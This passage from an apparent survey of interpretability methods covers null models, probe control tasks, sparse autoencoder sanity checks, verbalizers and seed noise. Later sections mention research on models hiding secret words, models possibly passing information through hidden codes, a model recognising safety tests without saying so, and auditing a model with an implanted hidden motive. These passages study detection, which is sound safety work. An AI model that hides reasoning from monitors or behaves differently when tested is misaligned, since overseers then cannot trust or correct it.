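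Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction to linear maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under conditions they consider reasonable. The most important are that every input leaves different activations at each layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it. The map can then contain the algorithm itself, whatever the network does, by working like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, works out the result the algorithm would have at that stage, and stores it in the first few numbers. After the swap, φ⁻¹ selects activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

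The proof shows that such a map exists, but training might never find it. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, which a random one does not. The experiments addressed both limitations. On the pairs task, a flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in a small network with random weights, where guessing would give 50%. The experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters used sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Kristi gives Juana a mango, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and outputs the other name.

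Random models of every size reached 100%. The trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, scored lower than their random versions. If IIA measured what a model had learned, these scores would mean that training had removed the algorithm. The team suggests that the activations of these small models become concentrated in few directions late in training, which makes the input harder for φ to read. That would fit the lookup-table account, in which φ has to identify the input and the network's computation doesn't help.

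Linear maps were a much better check. In the 410M model, which begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. A flexible eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues could not derive a general rule from it. Linear maps miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if any map is allowed, researchers will find any algorithm in any network. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

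Testing a map on new material offers some protection. The team's flexible maps worked on sentences outside their training set, but failed when those sentences contained new names. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm applies to any two people. A test set that differs from the training set in this way can reveal a flaw in a map that ordinary held-out sentences would not.

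### Many explanations for one small network

Unlike Sutter and colleagues, who fixed an algorithm and varied the network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a fixed network. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to allow a complete search.

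The same computation can have two explanations. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any value of h₁ above zero counts as true, h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "a and b", and the network answers yes when the first is true and the second is false. But if only the value 1 counts as true, h₁ computes XOR and the output copies it. Both accounts are correct for all four inputs, but an intervention can distinguish them in this case. Copying h₂ = 1 from the last row into the second row changes the output from 1 to −1, which wouldn't happen if the output only copied h₁.

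Interventions did not single out one explanation in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The team tested only two candidate algorithms on it, and both matched with an IIA of 1. Each algorithm also fitted several different sets of neurons. When the team instead started by looking for circuits, it found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each allowed several interpretations.

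Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always narrow the choice to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two neurons and answers yes if either is active. Each neuron alone can reproduce the network's behaviour, and the two circuits are equally small. Only intervening on the individual neurons shows that the full network uses both.

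These results help explain why random networks pass so many tests. If a method can choose among thousands of circuits, interpretations and locations, some combination may fit a network by chance, and the risk grows with the number of options. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that exhaustive searches of toy networks have found incompatible explanations for random ones as well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Scientists often accept several accounts of one thing, such as a chemical and a physical one, because the accounts serve different purposes. That reason doesn't apply here, since the team compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. A pragmatist could still accept any explanation that predicts how the network behaves and how to change it. This standard is reasonable, but it requires checking the predictions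 in new situations, where two explanations that fitted equally well may make different predictions.

### Is a random network a fair comparison?

The structure that SAEs find in random networks is real. A latent that responds to "papers" correctly describes the activations, and the structure it captures comes from the text and the architecture, which a trained model shares. On this view, it is wrong to count a match between trained and random networks as a failure of the method. Yona and Greenfeld made the same argument about random image classifiers that respond mainly to the digit in the picture.

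Probes show how much structure can be there before any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, averaged over all the words in a text. For the embeddings, the average is m = (1/n) Σ e_w, where e_w is the embedding of word w and n the number of words. A linear probe with weights v then computes

v · m = (1/n) Σ v · e_w,

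which amounts to giving each word its own score and averaging the scores. Random embeddings allow this too, because "awful" has a different embedding from "superb". The random layers above do not destroy all of it. The probes on trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a significance test could not distinguish any layer from 100 random copies of the network.

The result shows that accuracy above chance, which probing studies usually rely on, is weak evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because the embeddings already contain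 much of it.

Random networks are a useful comparison because most interpretability claims are about learning. When a researcher reports that a model represents some concept, readers assume that the model learned it in training. If a random network gives the same result, the researcher has no evidence for that. The method has still described the activations correctly, but the result doesn't support the conclusion about training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes reporting how far the trained model's result exceeds the random one's.

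In an experiment with Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. Using the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above the embeddings' level. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead. If the only baseline had been guessing, the probe's entire success would have been attributed to the layers, although most of the information was already in the embeddings.

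The objection is much weaker against the results on causal abstraction. A random model preserves information about who gave what to whom, but the claim being tested is that the model uses that information to name the recipient. A random model can't name the recipient, so an IIA of 100% for it is wrong.

Random networks also differ from trained ones in ways that have little to do with what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models, which keep the mean and variance of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than the step 0 model did. They suspect this is because weight size affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A method might pass a comparison with the step 0 model merely because it responds to weight size, so re-randomised weights are the stricter test.

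### Other null models

A fully random network lacks everything that training produced, so comparing a trained network with it can't show which part mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives that differ in what they leave intact, but it doesn't test most of them.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and text | Does the result need training at all? |
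| Layers random, embeddings trained | Also what the model learned about each token alone | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One layer random | All other layers | Does the result depend on what this layer learned? |
| Activations rotated | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Words shuffled | The network and the words in each text | Does the result depend on word order? |
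| Labels shuffled | The network, the texts and the number of each label | Does the method find a pattern when there is none? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the structure appear later in training? |

Researchers can also leave parts of an SAE untrained, which tests the method and leaves the model alone.

Rotation is the easiest of these to misread. It multiplies every activation vector h by the same matrix Q, chosen so that lengths and angles don't change. If a linear probe has weights v on the original activations, a probe with weights Qv makes the same predictions on the rotated ones, because (Qv) · (Qh) = v · h. Equal accuracy on rotated activations is therefore not evidence against a linear probe. Rotation is a useful control for claims about single neurons, because it replaces each neuron's value with a mixture of many neurons' values. It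 can also separate whether information is present from whether the network uses it. If the rotated activations are passed to the next layer, a probe can still recover the information, but the later layers, which were trained on the original activations, generally can't use it.

Randomising one layer keeps the comparison network close to the trained one, which suits claims about a specific layer, such as "layer 12 identifies the subject of the sentence". The test can mislead because the residual stream carries information past the random layer, so a result may persist even if the layer normally contributes to it. The random layer also adds noise to everything after it, which may remove a result that didn't depend on the trained layer.

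Shuffling needs no change to the network. Putting a text's words in random order removes its grammar but keeps its vocabulary, so a latent for the word "papers" should respond almost as before, while a latent for the subject of a verb should not. Shuffling the labels can reveal a more basic error, in which a probe with many adjustable weights and few examples memorises arbitrary labels. If the probe does well on shuffled labels during training, its training accuracy on the real labels means little.

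Partly trained checkpoints make the most demanding comparison, since the model already handles much of the language. They work best when researchers know what models learn at each stage of training. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that models learn syntax before meaning, and that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, form abruptly early in training. A checkpoint from just before that point is a good null model for a method meant to detect induction heads. The checkpoint may already contain parts of the mechanism, so a weak signal there is not necessarily a mistake, but a perfect score is more suspect. The 410M Pythia model could not yet do the task with two names at step 1,000, but the eight-layer alignment map still found the complete algorithm in it.

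## How much of a result comes from the method's own parts?

A researcher can also keep the trained model, rather than replacing it with a random network, and disable part of the method. Examples include training a probe on meaningless labels, fixing an SAE's latents at random directions, and withholding the activations from a verbalizer. If the score barely falls, the original score is not evidence that the disabled part worked as intended.

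### Probes that memorise

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of detecting something the model has already computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily this happens. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using a standard set of 45 tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, and no rule connects one word's tag with another's, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

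Selectivity compares the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so its slight advantage may come from its greater capacity. Cutting the larger probe to ten units barely lowered its score on the real tags. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

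On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% right. The control task randomly chose whether each distinct word would always attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The probe got 93.0% of these right, so its selectivity was −0.7.

In a control task, a word's random label has to stay the same every time the word occurs. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, and even a probe that memorises heavily would look selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as random labels for the inputs, without this requirement.

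### Selectivity also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang used linear probes to compare ELMo's two main layers with an untrained network that mixes information between words at random.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

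The second layer gives lower accuracy than the first, and hardly higher than no training, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned from context. That is plausible, but the table also shows that accuracy on random tags varies with the activations even when the probe type stays the same.

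*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because two of its tests disagreed. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test had suggested the opposite. The objection is sound, since random tags are easier to learn from activations that clearly record which word is present. Selectivity works best for choosing between probes on the same activations. When it is used to rank layers or models, it mixes what they represent with how easily a probe can recognise words in them.

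Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

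### Shuffled properties and persistent attention patterns

Property inference, which resembles probing, trains a mapping from a word's embedding to properties that people associate with what the word names, such as what a dog is and what it eats. Researchers often take accurate predictions as evidence that the embedding contains this knowledge. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) had planned to use property inference to study how language models represent abstraction, but the method failed their controls.

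They trained the mapping on BERT's embeddings with three published lists of properties, then with shuffled lists that kept only the sparsity and range of the values. The ceiling in the table is the score for predicting a list from itself. The McRae and Buchanan scores measure overlap between predicted and listed properties, while the Binder scores are rank correlations.

| Property list | Real | Ceiling | Shuffled | Ceiling, shuffled | Random numbers |
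|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In the paper's own figures, the real lists score about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones, which contradicts its description of the scores as nearly the same. The control does provide a better scale for reading the results. On the McRae list, a mapping can get 0.10 without any meaningful properties and can't get much above 0.27, so 0.25 is a strong result, though it would look poor on a scale from 0 to 1.

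Abdelhalim and colleagues also replaced each thing's category with a random one and left its other properties alone. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so they conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But we would expect a small drop anyway if most properties are unchanged. The score for the categories alone would be more informative.

They also tested attention maps, which show how much weight an attention head gives to each earlier or later word. A strong link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" might suggest that the head has learned that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog. But when the team shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the maps still appeared linguistically structured. The team found, too, that by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position had moved far from that word's embedding, so a line between two words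 may connect mixtures of many words. The second finding is more reliable, because the first depends on how the maps look, and the annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study saw patterns even in random sentences.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

For SAEs, the question is whether high scores mean that the latents match features the model uses. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data.

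They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error)/(variance of the data)

Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average and 1 for one that reconstructs its input perfectly. Recovery was measured by matching each true feature to the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with it, where 1 means the same direction.

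When all features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK applies the same limit on active latents to every data point, while BatchTopK limits the total across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit.

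In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct data without finding the features. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0), another along (0, 1), and both are active in the data point (1, 1). A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs this data point perfectly, but its cosine similarity with each feature is only 0.71.

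The figure of 7 to 9% overstates the failure. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest appear in only a few data points per million. An SAE that misses rare features therefore loses little of the data, although a safety researcher may care most about a rare feature. The version of the experiment with equally common features is stronger evidence, because its SAEs had no such reason to ignore most features.

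The features in both versions were also independent of one another, unlike those of real text. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, twice BatchTopK's 0.32, although the two differed less in the variance they explained (90% for TopK and 80% for BatchTopK).

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

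Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had random parts, using real activations. Each latent has encoder weights (a row of W in the earlier notation), which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction (a column of W′), which it adds to the reconstruction.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | When each latent is active |
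| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, to within about 37 degrees | When each latent is active, and its direction within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights | The activation thresholds and the directions |

The soft-frozen version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its random starting point. The idea came from observing an SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, most of its directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

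The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance, the team used three common tests:

- **Interpretability.** This is an auto-interpretability score like Heap and colleagues', except that it gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging which of 100 texts activate a latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** A classifier has to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single latent most closely associated with it. Guessing again gives 0.5.
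- **Causal editing.** The researcher swaps latent values to change one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target and at leaving the rest alone.

The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each test. The soft-frozen decoder provides the results for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder the one for probing. The fuller results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds, are less even:

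| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Choosing the best baseline each time is fair for the paper's central claim, that none of these scores can be used to certify an SAE, because a score is unreliable if even one random baseline matches it. The same comparison would not be good evidence that an SAE with random parts is as good as a trained one. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

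The editing scores should also be compared with about 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that changes nothing fails on the target but leaves everything else alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines came close to them there because none of the SAEs could edit much. One broken baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

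### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature of the model. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a similarity of 0.6 is still far from random. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

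Interpretability and probing scores are also limited as tests of the decoder because they depend only on when a latent is active, which the two decoder baselines are free to learn. Their good scores show that a latent can have a sensible description even if its direction is largely random, which matters to anyone who uses the direction to steer a model. The frozen-encoder baseline tests whether random activity patterns also score well. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so that score does fall when the relevant part is random. Its probing score of 0.64 is more troubling, because it keeps about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

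One defence of SAEs is that groups of latents may represent features together, even if single latents don't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the classifier use five latents. The trained BatchTopK SAE then scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80, and the gaps in other settings ranged from 3 to 8%. They consider these gaps too small to support the defence. The gaps do give it some support, since they were wider than with one latent in five of the six settings. But the defence doesn't help researchers who label, steer or remove latents one at a time, as most do.

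Another reply is that the scores are at fault and SAEs may still work. Korznikov and colleagues accept this and call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after randomising the model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and preferably with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each test separately. In their experiments, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

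### Verbalizers that never see the activations

A verbalizer is itself a language model and can give a fluent answer whatever activations it receives. Li and colleagues, whose experiment with invented people showed verbalizers reporting their own knowledge, also tested the verbalizer without giving it any activations. They used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers, with questions such as which currency a country uses. Normally, the target model reads a text that mentions the country, and the verbalizer answers from the target's activations. In the control, the same language model answers from the text.

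| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT trains the verbalizer for the task and Patchscopes does not, but neither did better on average than using the text alone. A high score on this benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model beyond the model's input text.

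The verbalizer never saw the text, so it must have extracted something from the activations, but it may have extracted the text itself, a shortcut called text inversion. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This copy again averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question. It did worse than LIT on the two about athletes and as well or better on the other four. Users learn only what they already know from text inversion, since they chose the text.

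Researchers trained target models on facts about invented people, then tested the LIT verbalizer using prompts that did not contain the answers. When the facts fitted common associations with the people's names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers on the shuffled version matched the original facts better than they matched the facts the target had learned, which is good evidence that it was guessing from the names.

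Both techniques scored zero on every question when the countries and foods were invented. This result is harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time, depending on the question.

### Controls in newer verbalizers

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) addresses text inversion with its own shuffled version of the test, using invented people. An activation oracle is a language model trained on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. The target's prompt was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle's training included no activations from the model that had learned the facts. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14%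 with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Text inversion can't explain these results, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data contained the answers.

Guessing is harder to rule out, because training may teach an oracle to give short, plausible answers. That would raise its score even if it read no more from the activations than the untrained model does, so the untrained model is a weak baseline. A better baseline would be the trained oracle applied to a version of the target model from before it learned the facts.

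The team also tried models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, it matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text output. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often output wrong guesses with no sign of uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

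A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without needing a question. Its verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran several controls at Anthropic and reported them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

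One check tested whether the two models were passing information through a hidden code, such as word choice or order, which could make the descriptions work for the reconstructor but mislead a human reader. The team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. When the team deleted single claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

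Another control steered the model in a random direction. When the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number even though the team asked for an odd one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. This increased odd answers more than the random direction did, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

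The team also estimated a noise floor, which is how much a method finds when there should be nothing to find. They wanted to know whether Opus recognises safety tests without saying so, and counted a transcript as positive if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to being tested. At that number of descriptions, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Opus never wrote that it suspected a test.

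Two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, so results just above 5% mean little. The team got better evidence by changing the model's situation. Steering Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measured rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.

These controls don't include the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably also score highly on the benchmarks that track how NLAs improve during training. They use those benchmarks only to compare NLAs with one another.

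The verbalizer's own knowledge is also a concern in their audit of a model with an implanted hidden motive. NLA descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study behind the motive, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. An auditor may not care whether the clue came from the activations or the verbalizer's weights, since both derive from the suspect model. The source matters a lot for the claim that the NLA reads activations, and a verbalizer copied from the model before it acquired the motive would test that claim more cleanly.

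## How large must a difference between two models be before it counts?

A researcher might apply one method to a small model and a large one and get average scores of 0.62 and 0.58. The gap may be an effect of size, but a second run on the small model, or a run on another small model trained from a different seed, might also have given 0.58. The gap of 0.04 is evidence about size only if it is larger than the gaps that arise when size stays the same.

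### Three sources of variation

| What changes | What stays the same | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random choices | The model | Noise in the method |
| The model's training seed | Size, training data and recipe | Noise in the method and differences between seeds |
| The property under study, such as size | As much else as possible | Both of these and any effect of the property |

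Two models of different sizes also start from different random weights, and the method runs separately on each, so any gap between them includes noise from both the weights and the method. A researcher has to measure the noise floor separately, meaning how much the output varies when nothing relevant about the model has changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which compares training recipes for a language model, repeated a recipe with only the seed changed and likens this to measuring one object twice to learn a ruler's precision. The usual error bar for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 percentage points, covers only the choice of questions, which the team found to be a smaller source of error than the seed.

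The noise floor can also differ from model to model. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how AI models count things in images, ran 18 combinations of model and condition three times each. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 percentage points. To count a difference between two single runs, the paper requires a gap of 1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation and √2 allows for noise in both runs. Pooling all the combinations gives σ = 0.70 and a threshold of 1.93 points. Pooling makes sense because three runs give a poor estimate of σ for any one combination, but the noisiest combination's own σ would give a threshold of about 6.8 points.

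### The example worked through

Suppose the researcher ran the method five times on each model and the standard deviation between runs was 0.03. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.03 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.019,

so the difference is 0.04/0.019 ≈ 2.1 standard errors. Ten runs and two estimated averages leave 8 degrees of freedom, for which the usual 5% threshold is 2.31. The result falls short. If the two models had the same true average, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time.

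This test covers only noise in the method. Suppose also that small models trained from different seeds have true averages with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that the same holds for large ones. The variance of the average for one size is then

σ²(seed)/(number of models) + σ²(run)/(number of models × runs per model).

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in game-playing agents, uses a fuller version of this formula. In the invented example, it gives:

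| Models of each size | Runs per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.027 |

With only one model of each size, the gap of 0.04 is smaller than one standard error. Running the method 100 times on the same two models barely reduces that error, but running it once on each of five models per size almost halves it. Enough runs on the same two models could show that they differ, but not that size is the reason.

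Comparing many pairs of models can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten models form 45 pairs, but one unusual model affects nine of them, so the pairs are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) computed its confidence intervals with pairs as the independent units and again with models as the independent units. The intervals based on models were two to three times as wide.

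Most models have no retrained copies. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges this serious obstacle and points researchers to Pythia and to OLMo 2, another open family. Without retrained copies, a researcher can still measure the method's noise and limit the conclusion to the models tested.

### Latents that depend on the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much SAEs vary when the language model stays fixed. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights differed.

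Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

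If a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, and 60% of the latents have no match, fine-tuning may have changed nothing, because a new SAE seed alone can produce that figure. The share of latents that a new seed leaves unmatched also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and more overlap after longer training. An older type of SAE, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on activity, showed more overlap than TopK SAEs. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on SAEs with the same settings as those in the comparison.

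A latent can have a high-scoring description and still have no match in another SAE. One unmatched latent's description, about definite articles and other words in legal language, scored 0.91. The description of the closest latent in the other SAE, about punctuation and short linking words, scored 0.46.

Using the same seed throughout can create the opposite error by making SAEs look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped another team match latents between the collection's adjacent layers. Agreement between SAEs is better evidence if their seeds differ.

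*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports less discouraging results from 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. An average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction, much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often.

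Unstable latents may also be different descriptions of the same part of activation space. For example, one SAE could have three latents pointing along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has latents along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

No latent in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so the matching rule finds no shared latents, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The paper found that the unstable latents from one seed span a space that also fits those from other seeds well. However, these spaces have an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so they would overlap considerably by chance. The result supports comparing groups of latents across seeds, but not making claims about individual latents.

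### Scores that depend on the seed

Comparing only overall scores avoids the matching problem, but scores are noisy too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran common SAE tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He calculated from the spread that two single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
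|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing, success at changing the target | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Damage to one probe but not others when 50 latents are removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

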